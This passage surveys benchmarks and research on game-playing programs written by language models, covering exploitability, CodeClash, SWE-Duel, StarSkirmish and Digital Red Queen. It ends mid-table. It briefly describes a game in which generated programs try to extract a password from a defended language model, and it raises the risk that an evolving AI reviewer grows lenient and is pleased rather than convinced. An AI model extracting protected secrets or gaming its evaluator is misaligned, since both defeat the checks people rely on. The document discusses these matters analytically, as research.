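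In one setup, the Mistral model played Leduc hold'em so rigidly that whenever it had the same legal actions, it chose the same one regardless of its cards. Such play should be easy to exploit, but the rigidity came partly from the test setup, in which the models always gave their most likely reply. Of the 46 combinations that could show such rigidity, 16 were completely rigid, and adding a little randomness to the replies cut this to 5. Kingston and colleagues' method also penalizes a model for leaving equilibrium play to exploit a weak opponent, so the scores don't directly measure exploitability. Much larger models may play quite differently.

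Programs that language models write are easier to test. In *Code-Space Response Oracles*, Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write programs for 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, with each new program meant to beat a mix of the earlier ones. They then played the resulting programs against 43 bots, mostly from old programming competitions, and recorded the worst average loss to any one bot. With the most thorough search for improvements, the worst loss was 25 points. When Gemini got no information about its opponents, the worst loss was 614 points, even though those programs won by an average of 135 points across all 43 bots.

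The worst loss in a fixed pool is also only a lower bound on the worst possible loss, and it depends heavily on the pool. For Leduc hold'em, Hennes and colleagues used just three opponents: an equilibrium bot, one that always calls and one that always folds. The best set of programs lost to the equilibrium bot by only 4.4 points over 100 hands. None of the three opponents looks for weaknesses, so the small loss is weak evidence that the programs have none.

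None of these studies of language models trained an opponent against a frozen model, and cost is probably one reason. Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 on 5,000 hands with GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, or about 38 cents a hand. LBR may have to query the model for each of 1,326 possible hands at every bet size it considers. With two bet sizes, that could cost roughly $1,000 a hand. A submitted program is just code, which a benchmark can run millions of times for very little money, so designers who score programs have less excuse for leaving exploitability out.

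### Whether the worst case matters

One objection is that a program may never meet its worst-case opponent. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since its release in 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before they did. Ranking by exploitability alone would also put a bot that folds every hand above Slumbot, which is absurd if the goal is to find good poker players.

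The objection is even stronger in games where players can gain by cooperating. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes an ordinary search for a damaging opponent in a coin-collecting game. The opponent it found stopped collecting coins, which reduced every program's reward to zero, so the results didn't show how the programs differed. A modified search that ruled out this kind of sabotage found a real weakness. One program relied on players always moving around each other clockwise, and its reward fell from 240 with a copy of itself to 4.6 with an opponent that didn't move that way.

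The usual reply is that a published weakness is easy to copy, even if it took a lot of compute to find. The ring attack took more than 2,000 GPU-days to discover, and a strong human player then learned it from game records. Publication also helps defenders. KataGo's developers stopped the original attacker within months, but they could keep training their program. A program submitted to a benchmark doesn't change, so if later entrants can read its code or match logs, they can all use the same weakness against it.

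## Tournaments between programs written by language models

In most of the contests so far, nobody could repair a program once a rival had found its weakness. CodeClash, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2025, lets the language models that wrote the programs rewrite them after every round. Two models play 15 rounds, and whichever wins more rounds wins the tournament. If they win the same number, the model that won a round most recently wins the tournament.

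### One round of CodeClash

BattleSnake is one of CodeClash's six games, or arenas. Each program steers a snake around an 11-by-11 grid. The snake has to eat to stay alive, and it dies if it runs into a wall or a snake's body.

A round starts with the edit phase. Each model works in its own container, an isolated environment that holds the game's documentation, a copy of the game engine and a simple working bot. Its only tool is bash, the command language of a Linux terminal. It runs one command, reads the output and then runs the next. The phase ends after 30 turns or $1 of model usage, and the code then in the folder goes into the match. No model reached the dollar limit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually took 23 turns, while GPT-5 and o3 typically stopped after about 15.

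The model retains no memory of earlier rounds, so it has to save anything worth keeping to a file. It also has no access to its rival's code, except in a separate open-code experiment.

CodeClash then copies both programs into a third container, where neither model can type commands, and checks that they are valid. In BattleSnake, for example, the bot has to be in a file called main.py that contains a function for choosing moves. CodeClash then shuffles the order of the players in case one position has an advantage. When Yang and colleagues had identical programs play each other, only Battlecode 2025, a game outside the main six, favored one side. Shuffling brought the win rate to 50%.

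The two programs now play 1,000 games, and the one that wins more of them wins the round, so a score of 501–499 counts as much as 1,000–0. Close rounds are therefore partly a matter of luck, since two evenly matched programs will often produce a result like 515–485. CodeClash then copies the results and the game logs into both models' folders, and the next edit phase begins.

### When a program doesn't run

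A model can break its own program while trying to improve it. If only one of two programs passes the validity check, the model that wrote it wins the round without playing. If neither passes, the round is a tie. With three or more players, the valid programs compete without the others.

A missing bracket lowers a model's position on the leaderboard as much as a bad strategy does. Counting rounds lost this way is fair in one sense, because a snake that doesn't move is worthless, and excluding them would reward models for being unreliable. But it also means that a model may win only because the other program crashed.

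*Coaching Qwen3 Coder 30B to Think Like a CodeClash Arena Agent* (Zhang, September 2026) shows how much failed programs can affect results for weaker models. The study covers only BattleSnake. Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, on recordings of other models playing CodeClash, then excluded from the win counts all-or-nothing rounds, which typically come from a failed program. When the model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's recordings played the untrained version, only 3 of 15 rounds counted.

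A second version learned mainly from recordings in which the model checked its code after changing it. It lost to the untrained model, winning 3 rounds, losing 6 and tying 3. Another three rounds ended in failures, mostly by the untrained model. If all three had gone to the trained version under CodeClash's rule, the score would have been 6–6.

Zhang's best version trained on up to 430 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's recorded rounds, with notes explaining what Claude had observed and why it acted. It beat the larger Qwen3 Coder Plus 12–0. That score leaves out three rounds, mostly because Qwen3 Coder Plus's program had failed. It then lost 15–0 to Claude 4.5 with no failures on either side, so writing code that runs was evidently not enough to win.

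SWE-Duel, the benchmark in which one agent hides a bug and another repairs it, has a similar rule. If an agent can't produce a valid task within five attempts, its opponent gets the point. Minn and colleagues report that this decided 281 of the 1,500 turns in their mid-2026 tournament. MiniMax M3 produced valid tasks for only 5 of the 15 software projects. Its bugs defeated the other agent in 2.0% of all its turns as the bug's author, but in 6.0% of the turns for which it produced a valid task. Minn and colleagues report both kinds of figure, which seems the best solution, since only the first reflects how reliably an agent produces valid tasks.

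### Results of the 2025 tournaments

Yang and colleagues tested eight models, all from 2025. Each of the 28 possible pairs played ten tournaments in each of the six arenas, for a total of 1,680. Besides BattleSnake, the arenas were Core War, no-limit Texas hold'em, Halite (a fight for territory), RoboCode (a tank battle) and RobotRumble (a battle between teams of robots).

The table gives the models' Elo ratings, a scale on which a larger gap means a more one-sided expected result.

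| Model | Overall | Best arena | Worst arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | Core War, 1641 | Poker, 1248 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | Poker, 1599 | Core War, 1199 |
| o3 | 1343 | Halite, 1576 | Poker, 1277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1223 | RobotRumble, 1361 | RoboCode, 1033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1200 | Poker, 1429 | Core War, 926 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1125 | RoboCode, 1315 | Poker, 978 |
| Grok Code Fast | 1004 | Core War, 1170 | Halite, 824 |
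| Qwen3 Coder | 952 | RobotRumble, 1057 | Halite, 784 |

First-placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 is rated 437 points above last-placed Qwen3 Coder, so it should win about 93% of their tournaments. The highest ratings are much closer together. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly resampled the tournaments and recalculated the ratings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed first about 90% of the time.

The models' ranking changes considerably from one arena to another, so the overall rating depends heavily on which games the designers chose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came only fourth in poker, and GPT-5 only fourth in Core War. GPT-5 mini came second in BattleSnake and poker but last in Core War, almost tied with Qwen3 Coder. Ratings for single arenas have margins of error of roughly 40 to 70 points, so the gap between third and fourth place in poker means little, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's 351-point deficit to GPT-5 there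 is far too large to be due to chance.

Models rarely recovered from a loss. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all its rounds but less than a third of those right after a loss. For o3, the figures were 65% and 26%. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model less than 10%.

Yang and colleagues attribute the low comeback rates to models failing to rethink strategies that aren't working. They may be right, but the rates are poor evidence for this because they could be just as low if the models never edited their programs. Suppose a model's starting program always beats 71% of its rivals and always loses to the other 29%. Without any edits, it wins 71% of its rounds overall but never wins a round after losing one to the same rival. A loss often just means that the model is facing a rival that is better at that game. The actual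 tournaments were similarly lopsided. In most arenas, models tended to win either a large share of the 15 rounds or very few.

The records of what models did during the edit phase are better evidence. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 read these records and answer three questions about each round. Three of the authors also judged 100 of the records, and GPT-5 agreed with their majority 88% to 94% of the time, depending on the question.

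In more than 65% of rounds, each model except the two Claude Sonnets made changes that nothing it had seen in the logs or its own tests could justify. For o3, the figure was almost 80%. Often the model had read only the first few lines of a log, which don't show how the game ended.

Another measure was whether the model made unsupported claims about why it had lost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in more than 17% of rounds on average, and in 46% of BattleSnake rounds.

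Claude Sonnet 4.5 tested its changes, either with practice games or with tests of the code, in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about one in five. The prompt had suggested practice games against old versions, which models could run using only the terminal. Trouble with the terminal probably doesn't explain much of the missing testing, since more than 80% of failed commands were followed immediately by one that worked.

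It isn't clear how much these habits hurt a model's results. o3 came third, well ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, despite having one of the worst records for both justifying and testing its changes. A model with enough prior knowledge of a game may write a good program at the start and gain little from the logs. An experiment that made the same model test its changes in some tournaments and not in others would be more informative.

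### Six players at once

Yang and colleagues also ran 20 Core War tournaments with six models in each. The ranking was the same as in two-player Core War, except that GPT-5 and Grok Code Fast swapped places. They had been only 29 points apart, so the swap could easily be due to chance.

With six models playing, the winner changed from one round to the next 48.4% of the time, compared with 18.2% with two. Some of this difference comes from the number of players, because a winner picked at random each round would change five times out of six with six players and half the time with two. Relative to those rates, the six-player game was still more volatile.

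Winners also took a smaller share of the points with six players than with two, 28.6% on average instead of 78.0%. But an equal share is also smaller with six players, 16.7% instead of 50%, so in both cases the winner got a little over one and a half times an equal share.

More players also make it harder to work out why a program won. It might have beaten everyone, or two strong rivals might have destroyed each other first. Yang and colleagues tried matches with more players only in Core War, so the results could be quite different in six-player poker or BattleSnake.

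### The ladder of human-written programs

A model that beats seven other models might still be a poor programmer, so Yang and colleagues also compared models with people. They collected 58 human-written programs for RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, ranked each set by having every program play every other, and then had models work up the ranking from the weakest program.

A model starts with the code of the weakest human program. It plays seven rounds against each opponent and edits its code between rounds. To move up to the next opponent, it must win the last round and, according to the paper's main text, a majority of the seven. The appendix requires only three wins, including the last round. The model keeps its edited code as it moves up, and the human programs never change. Its score is the rank of the strongest program it beat in the best of five attempts.

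No model reached the top of either ladder. The other results are hard to interpret because it isn't clear which end of the ranking is the best. The next table compares the ladder scores with the same models' Elo ratings in the same two games.

| Model | RobotRumble ladder (58 programs) | RobotRumble Elo | Core War ladder (264 programs) | Core War Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43 | 1423 | 205 | 1641 |
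| GPT-5 | 51 | 1293 | 201 | 1199 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 1044 | 233 | 1043 |
| GPT-5 mini | 57 | 1092 | 260 | 926 |

According to the appendix, the ranking runs from weakest to strongest. A score of 57 out of 58 would mean that GPT-5 mini beat every human program except the best, and Yang and colleagues do call it the best result. But this would make GPT-5 mini the strongest of the four models on both ladders, even though it came last in the Core War tournaments. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be the weakest of the four in RobotRumble, even though it had the highest rating of all eight models in that game.

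The results make much more sense if rank 1 is instead the strongest program. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would then have beaten the 16 weakest RobotRumble programs and GPT-5 mini only the two weakest. In Core War, GPT-5 would have beaten 64 of the 264 programs, compared with 60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 32 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT-5 mini. The order of the models would then nearly match their Elo ratings, and Yang and colleagues write that the two are broadly consistent. This reading is probably right, although it contradicts the appendix.

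It also fits better with the paper's abstract, which claims that top models "lose every round against expert human programmers". Yang and colleagues kept that claim in the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. The claim seems to come from an earlier test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost all 150 rounds to one strong RobotRumble program. It can't be literally true of the ladder under either reading, because a model has to win rounds against a human program to get any score. The ladder probably supports a more limited claim, that the models of 2025 could beat the weaker human programs but were far below the best ones.

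### Bidding for deliveries

Student programmers also did better than language models in a simulated delivery market. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (Danassis, 2025) compared 40 programs written by language models with 17 written by people before such models existed. Twelve of the 17 came from a 2020 graduate course, where students had two to three weeks for the assignment. Staff of the university's AI laboratory wrote the other five as baselines.

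Each program runs a delivery company with two vehicles. An auctioneer offers delivery jobs one at a time, and the lowest bidder gets the job and is paid its bid. After the auction, each company plans its routes. Its profit is the total it is paid minus the cost of driving.

Bidding is difficult because the cost of a job depends on the other jobs a company has won. Suppose that driving a parcel from Bern to Basel costs 100, but adding a second parcel to the same trip costs only 10 more. A company can bid 80 for the first parcel and lose 20 on it. If a second parcel for Basel comes up, the company can bid 90 and make 80, while a rival without a vehicle going that way would lose money by matching the bid. The company ends up 60 ahead, but if the second parcel never comes, it loses 20. A good program has to estimate how likely such later jobs are and guess its rivals' costs from their earlier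 bids, all within a time limit.

Danassis ran 12 tournaments with nearly 40,000 matches. Programs written by students consistently took the top five places. Of the 40 programs written by language models, 33 lost to very simple baselines, one of which bids a fixed amount based on expected cost. The models included GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, so the results reflect the models of 2025. The models' code ran without syntax errors, which suggests that their programs lost because of poor bidding and planning, not forfeits.

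Danassis also asked the best-performing language model to improve the winning student program, and the new version came tenth. A model with access to the old version could have caught the decline by playing the two versions against each other, as with the untested changes in CodeClash.

Danassis selected the 12 student programs from the class, so they aren't a random sample, and a couple of weeks is a long time to work on one program. The comparison with the baselines is more damaging, because the baselines don't need that much effort.

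### StarSkirmish and its fixed roster

*StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, October 2026) gave nine models one hour each to write a bot for StarCraft: Brood War, a war game in which players build bases and armies. Each model starts with a skeleton bot that only mines. During the hour, the model can compile its bot, play practice games and read summaries of them. As in CodeClash, whatever is in the folder at the end is the entry.

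Each model had five separate attempts to write a bot. Every finished bot then played 18 games against each of 13 fixed opponents: ten competitive bots written by people and three simple demonstration bots. A model's score is the average percentage of games its five bots won.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came first and GPT-6.1 Sol second, at just over a tenth of Astra's cost. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39. The order of those three isn't meaningful, especially since Gemini's best and worst attempts were 18 points apart.

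Even GPT-6 Astra won only 7% of its games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. The one-hour limit explains some of the low win rate, as McPheeters acknowledges. But the conditions were easier than in real StarCraft bot tournaments, because all the games took place on three two-player maps.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon began playing them early in the hour, while their own bots were still losing. Some of the weaker models rarely or never played them. Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception, scoring 37 after practicing almost entirely against weaker bots.

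Losing to strong opponents may be good training, since matches against the demonstration bots reveal little about how to improve a bot that already beats them. But the evidence is a correlation across nine models, and better models might both write better bots and choose better practice opponents. An experiment could settle this by assigning practice opponents at random.

The finding is also limited because no opponents were held out for scoring. Models could practice against all 13 bots that decided their scores, so a model that practiced against the strongest seven had already faced more than half of them. The scores therefore measure how well models can prepare for known opponents within an hour, and a bot with a high score might do much worse against an unfamiliar opponent.

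### What moving rivals and fixed rosters measure

StarSkirmish used to have changing opponents, in a sense. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, September 2026) describes the first version, in which the 50 bots written by language models also played each other and the ratings came from all the games. Version 0.2 dropped the games between those bots, so a new model's bots can now get a score without anyone replaying the older bots' games, and scores from different years will be easier to compare.

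The models in CodeClash play only each other, so if all eight improved equally at programming, their ratings could stay the same. Adding a ninth model on the same terms would take 480 more tournaments, or 600 hours of running time at the average of 75 minutes each. The original eight models would also still have to be available.

A moving rival also makes it hard to tell whether a model is improving. Let xₜ and yₜ be the two models' programs in round t, and u(xₜ, yₜ) the first program's score. The change in that score from one round to the next has two parts:

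u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) − u(xₜ, yₜ) = [u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ) − u(xₜ, yₜ)] + [u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) − u(xₜ₊₁, yₜ)].

The change in a program's win rate from one round to the next combines the effect of the model's own changes with the effect of its rival's. Suppose a program wins 60% of its games in round 4 and 55% in round 5, but the round 5 version would have won 70% against the rival's round 4 program. The model's changes gained 10 points, and the rival's took away 15. In CodeClash, GPT-5's win rate fell over the course of the tournaments while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose, but this alone doesn't show that GPT-5's programs got worse. Playing each new program against the rival's previous one would separate the two effects with little extra effort, since the models would have no further work to do.

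Opponents on a fixed roster never change, so a higher score has to come from the model's own changes or from luck. But they also can't respond to what the model does. A StarSkirmish bot can have an obvious weakness and keep its score indefinitely if none of the 13 opponents attacks it. In CodeClash, a rival has up to 14 chances to read the logs and write code that exploits the weakness. The 2025 models often wasted those chances, so rivals probably exploited weaknesses less than CodeClash's design allows, and better models would make it a harder test.

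Designers can also combine a tournament with a test against one fixed opponent. After the tournament in SWE-Duel, Minn and colleagues had one agent, GLM-5.2, try to repair every bug that the others had written. Bugs by Claude Opus 4.8, run with the same simple tools as GLM-5.2, won 27.3% of the time in the tournament and 26.7% of the time against GLM-5.2. Kimi K2.7 Code's rate fell from 17.9% to zero, and Minn and colleagues suspect that its tournament wins came from a few weak opponents. That is plausible, but Kimi had only 13 bugs in the test, and with a true rate of 17.9% it would still score zero about 8% of the time.

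## Why fixed opponents produce specialists and changing opponents produce generalists

A program built to beat one opponent is often a specialist: it beats that opponent and loses to most others. A generalist also beats opponents it has never faced. The KataGo attackers were extreme specialists. They beat one of the best Go programs in the world but lost to human amateurs.

Digital Red Queen is the most direct experiment on what produces specialists and generalists. Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other in shared memory. The experiment is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that a species must keep adapting just to hold its place among competitors that are adapting too.

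### How Digital Red Queen works

The method starts with one program, w₀. In round 1, a search looks for a program w₁ that beats w₀. In round 2, it looks for a w₂ that does well in a battle against both w₀ and w₁, with all three in the same memory. The winner of each round joins the opponents and never changes afterwards.

In each round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, proposes the edits. It gets a short manual for Core War's language and an existing program to try to improve, but no information about how the program did in battle.

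The search uses a method called MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use. A new program competes only with the current occupant of its cell, so a weak program with unusual behavior can survive long enough for later edits to make it strong. Small edits to Core War programs often ruin them, so a search that keeps only the best program so far easily gets stuck. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, the programs did worse, especially in later rounds.

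In a battle between N programs that lasts T steps, the score of program i is

fitness(i) = Σ (N/T) · Aᵢ(t) / [A₁(t) + … + A_N(t)], summed over every step t,

where Aᵢ(t) is 1 if program i is still alive at step t and 0 if it isn't. The survivors thus split N/T equally at each step. With two programs, each gets 1 if neither dies. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5.

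The formula rewards surviving and killing early. In a larger battle, a program also gains when other programs kill its opponents, so a high score against ten opponents at once doesn't guarantee that it could beat each of them one-on-one.

### A specialist for every opponent

In the first experiment, which stopped after one round, Kumar and colleagues ran 294 separate searches of 1,000 steps, each against a different human-written program. Together, the resulting programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human programs, but a single one beat or tied only 27.9% on average. The model's first attempts, made without any search, beat 1.7% on average.

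The 96.3% figure counts a human program if any of the 294 evolved programs at least tied with it. This is like choosing the best program for each opponent after seeing all the results. Let s(x, y) be 1 if program x beats or ties program y, and 0 otherwise. The collective figure is

average over y of [ max over x of s(x, y) ],

whereas the best single program scores

max over x of [ average over y of s(x, y) ],

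which can be much lower. At rock-paper-scissors, always-rock, always-paper and always-scissors together beat every program that repeats one move, but each of them beats only one of the three.

The collective figure also rises with the number of programs. If each program beat or tied a random 27.9% of opponents, independently of the others, ten programs would together beat or tie 96%. Real results aren't independent, because some opponents are hard for every program, but the collective figure can be high even if no single program is good.

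### What changes over many rounds

In the second experiment, Kumar and colleagues started 96 runs from different human-written programs and continued them for many rounds. They measured each champion's "generality", the share of 317 human programs that it beat or tied one on one. Each run had trained against at most one human program, its starting point, so nearly all 317 were held-out opponents.

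Average generality rose with the number of rounds. One program, Spiral Bomber Optimized v22, beat 80.1% of the human programs and beat or tied 84.5%. Kumar and colleagues picked it as an example of a strong program, so it isn't typical.

Generality rose even when each new program faced only the latest champion. Using the last ten champions instead of one led to 77% fewer cycles, in which program a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. With only the latest champion to beat, a search can return to a strategy that lost several rounds ago, because the programs that beat it are no longer in the battle.

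The changing opponents may not fully explain the rise. Each round starts from the earlier champions, so later programs also result from more searching. A run that made the same number of edits against one fixed opponent would separate the two explanations, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one.

Kumar and colleagues also found that separate runs became more alike in behavior, which they measured by a program's scores against each of the human programs. The code didn't become more alike, at least as measured by a text-embedding model, which turns source code into a list of numbers. They compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals.

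The convergence was weak. It appeared only in statistics across many runs, some runs didn't show it, and on the fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The rise in generality could also explain some of it. If two programs each beat 80% of the same opponents, at least 60% of those opponents must lose to both, however differently the two programs play.

### Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles

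Kumar and colleagues present Digital Red Queen as a minimal version of older methods. One of these is fictitious play, from 1951, in which each player plays the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to an equilibrium.

Rock-paper-scissors shows why averaging over earlier opponents matters. If each new program has to beat only the previous one, the sequence repeats rock, paper, scissors forever. If each has to do well against all earlier programs, weighted equally, the sequence still cycles, but it stays on each move for longer and longer, and the overall share of each move approaches a third. Each program still plays only one move, so none is a generalist, and only a random mixture of them is hard to exploit.

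Digital Red Queen looks for a single program that can cope with all its predecessors. That goal is more realistic in Core War, where one program can combine strategies. For example, one evolved program both copies itself and bombs its opponents.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced a more general method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It plays every program in a pool against every other and uses the results to give each program a weight. It then trains a new program as a best response to the weighted pool, adds it to the pool and repeats. Equal weights give fictitious play, and putting all the weight on the newest program gives the endless cycle. The weights can also come from the equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a program from the pool. But an equilibrium may give some programs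 no weight, and the new program may then not learn to handle situations that only those programs create. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every program at least a small weight.

A changing opponent isn't always enough to produce a generalist. In "A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning", pairs of neural networks trained together at laser tag, so each network's opponent changed throughout. When networks were then paired with partners from separate runs that differed only in their random seed, the two players' combined points fell by 34.2% on the smallest map and by 71.7% on the largest. With an approximate version of PSRO, they fell by 5.5% and 15.0%. Combined points measure how well two networks suit each other rather than which one wins, but the networks had evidently learned habits that worked only with their training partners. In two other games, where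 the players depended less on each other, changing partners made almost no difference.

### The same methods with code from language models

*Foundation Model Self-Play* (Dharna, Lu and Clune, 2025) used GPT-4o to write the programs for both sides of a chase, in which a fast car with a wide turning circle pursues a slower but more agile target. The simplest version keeps one program per side, and GPT-4o rewrites each based on its result against the other. A second version keeps every new kind of program, however badly it plays. A third also keeps new kinds of program, but if a program resembles an existing one, it keeps only the better one.

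The first and third versions produced evaders as good as the best human-written one, and all three produced pursuers at least as good as the human-written ones. A control in which GPT-4o rewrote programs without access to any results also did both. Dharna and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o had already learned a lot about this kind of problem. If so, the chase is a poor test of whether changing opponents help.

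In the second game, programs had to get a password out of a language model protected by one of seven fixed defenses. As in the first game, the searches produced many specialists but no generalist. They found programs that beat each of the first six defenses, but none that beat the seventh, which combined four of the earlier ones.

Hennes and colleagues, whose rock-paper-scissors programs were discussed earlier, used PSRO and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new program. Gemini usually did better when the prompt described the five opponents with the most weight in the equilibrium than when it described every opponent above a minimum weight. This is probably because the equilibrium often puts nearly all its weight on the newest program, so a minimum weight can leave only one opponent in the prompt.

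Their results also show that a generalist can be hard to beat without winning much. The programs from the most thorough search won by an average of only 50 points against the same 43 bots, and their worst loss was 25. Those from a simpler search won by an average of 160, with a worst loss of 38. Hennes and colleagues explain that weak programs drop out of the equilibrium, so a thorough search gives little reward for exploiting them. The variation between runs could explain the difference in worst losses, but the difference in average winnings is too large to be chance.

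*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) came closer to providing the control that Digital Red Queen lacked. It compared three methods in which a language model rewrites programs that play three-a-side capture the flag. Each method got 400 rewriting steps, and the final programs played five familiar and five held-out opponents. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the rewriting, the better of the two methods with a fixed opponent pool won 78.0% of games against familiar opponents and 34.2% against held-out ones. The paper's own method, which adds each new champion to the pool, won 74.3% against familiar opponents and 61.7% against held-out ones.

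But their method also gives extra weight to the hardest opponent and confirms champions with 20 games per opponent instead of three. The extra games may have mattered most. In early tests, scores from three games had almost no correlation with scores from 20 to 40. When Li and colleagues removed one feature at a time, removing the 20-game check lowered the final score most, from 0.521 to 0.385, while removing the champions lowered it to 0.450. They ran each test only once, and removing all three features lowered the score less than removing the 20-game check alone, so the exact figures are unreliable.

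### Changing the judge as well

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets the judge improve along with the programs it scores. In one experiment, an agent writes scientific papers and an AI reviewer accepts or rejects them, while a search keeps editing the code of both. The danger is that the reviewer becomes more lenient, and scores rise without the papers getting better.

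To prevent this, they divide the search into stages and freeze the reviewer within each stage. At the end of a stage, a new reviewer can replace the old one only if it does better on a fixed test, which includes papers with known accept or reject decisions. The search then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar rule that ranks game programs only on matches against the current opponents, so that old wins over weaker ones don't count.

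Iacob and colleagues also rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. A reviewer evolved without this reward accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones, while a reviewer evolved with it accepted both at about the same rate. The second reviewer was less accurate on papers with known decisions, though it still got 80% right.

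A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the new writer's papers and 21.8% of those from a writer trained with a fixed reviewer, with nearly equal resources used for search. One of the four reviewers came from the same search as the new writer, but without that reviewer the rates were still 42% and 26%. No human reviewer read the papers, so some of the gain may be skill at pleasing AI reviewers.

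The results for mathematical proofs were less impressive. When the searches used equal resources, the new prover was no better than the one with a fixed grader. After a longer search, it scored 4.33 out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a hand-designed prover, but it lost that lead without the grader from its own search.

### What a pool has to contain

An agent that does well against familiar opponents may do much worse against unfamiliar ones, as the drop from 78.0% to 34.2% in capture the flag shows. A pool therefore needs held-out opponents with varied strategies. Ten slightly different bombers test a Core War program in much the same way as one does, so the pool should also include copiers and scanners.

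Comparing opponents' results is a better check for variety than comparing their source code, since programs with very different code can behave alike. If two opponents beat and lose to the same programs, the second adds little. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) distinguishes self-play, which looks for the most robust program, from a search for all the ways to beat a given opponent. The latter is probably more useful for filling a pool of opponents.

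Opponents should also vary in strength, because a pool of only the best programs might not show whether a program can beat ordinary ones. Dharna and colleagues had only a few human-written programs as outside opponents for their chase, so they combined these with the three best programs from each run and 15 random ones to make a shared pool.

Testing against more opponents also gives a more precise estimate of how widely a program can win. Suppose a program beats 8 of 10 held-out opponents drawn at random from a larger group. It could plausibly beat anywhere from 44% to 97% of the whole group. If it beats 80 of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. Playing more games against the same ten opponents makes each result more reliable but adds no information about the rest of the group.

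Even a large and varied pool only tests a program against opponents that weren't built to beat it. Kumar and colleagues' single-round experiment suggests that such a test misses many weaknesses. Using only a small language model and 1,000 search steps per target, the 294 searches found at least one program that won outright against 89.1% of the human programs. To measure how well a program holds up once rivals can study it, benchmark designers also have to train new opponents against each program after its author submits it.

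## Finding an opponent's weakness from its play or its code

To beat a particular program, an agent first has to find out how that program plays. Usually it has only records of past matches, though sometimes it can also read the source code. Researchers call the use of match records opponent modeling. The agent, or the program it writes, observes the opponent's moves, predicts the next one and picks the move that does best against the prediction. It also has to avoid becoming predictable, because the opponent may be modeling it too.

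Programs can exploit an opponent's weaknesses even in rock-paper-scissors, where random play breaks even on average. In the essay *Rock Paper Scissors is not solved, in practice*, a hobbyist describes spending about 20 hours writing bots for the game. The hobbyist's best bots won about 60–65% of their matches against the field, and the top bots won close to 80%. These win rates were possible only because most of the other bots had patterns in their play.

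### How Iocaine Powder predicts and avoids prediction

In September 1999 Darse Billings ran the first international programming competition for RoShamBo, another name for rock-paper-scissors. The competition didn't allow purely random programs. Billings (1999) explained in a question-and-answer post, *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, that such a program "is guaranteed to finish in the middle of the pack", though one placed 20th out of 25 in a rerun by McCracken and Bowling. The entries also played a standard set of "dummy bots", as Billings later described in a journal article, so programs benefited from spotting simple patterns quickly.

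Dan Egnor's Iocaine Powder won. It is named after the poison in *The Princess Bride*, in which two men try to outguess each other over which cup of wine is poisoned. According to the web post *Iocaine Powder* (2019), a comment in the program's source code uses the same reasoning about an opponent who might know the strategy, and might know that Iocaine Powder knows this.

The program starts with ordinary predictions. One method counts how often the opponent has played each move. Another looks for an earlier point in the match where the last few moves were the same as now, and predicts that the opponent will do what it did then. Suppose this second method predicts paper. There are three ways to use the prediction:

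- Play scissors, which beats paper.
- Assume that the opponent expects scissors and will play rock, so play paper.
- Assume that the opponent expects paper and will play scissors, so play rock.

A fourth layer would assume that the opponent expects rock and will play paper, so it would choose scissors again. Three layers are therefore enough, no matter how many times the players second-guess each other.

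Iocaine Powder also runs each prediction method on its own past moves, as an opponent might. If the method predicts that Iocaine Powder will play rock, a clever opponent will play paper, so Iocaine Powder should play scissors. Two more layers of the same reasoning bring the total to six candidate moves for each prediction method.

The layers alone can't settle anything, since the three layers built on one prediction recommend three different moves. Iocaine Powder chooses between them by keeping score. After each round it works out how every candidate would have done, and it favors those with the best records. Here is what 20 rounds might look like against an opponent that usually anticipates the obvious reply:

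| Use of the prediction | Wins | Losses | Ties | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
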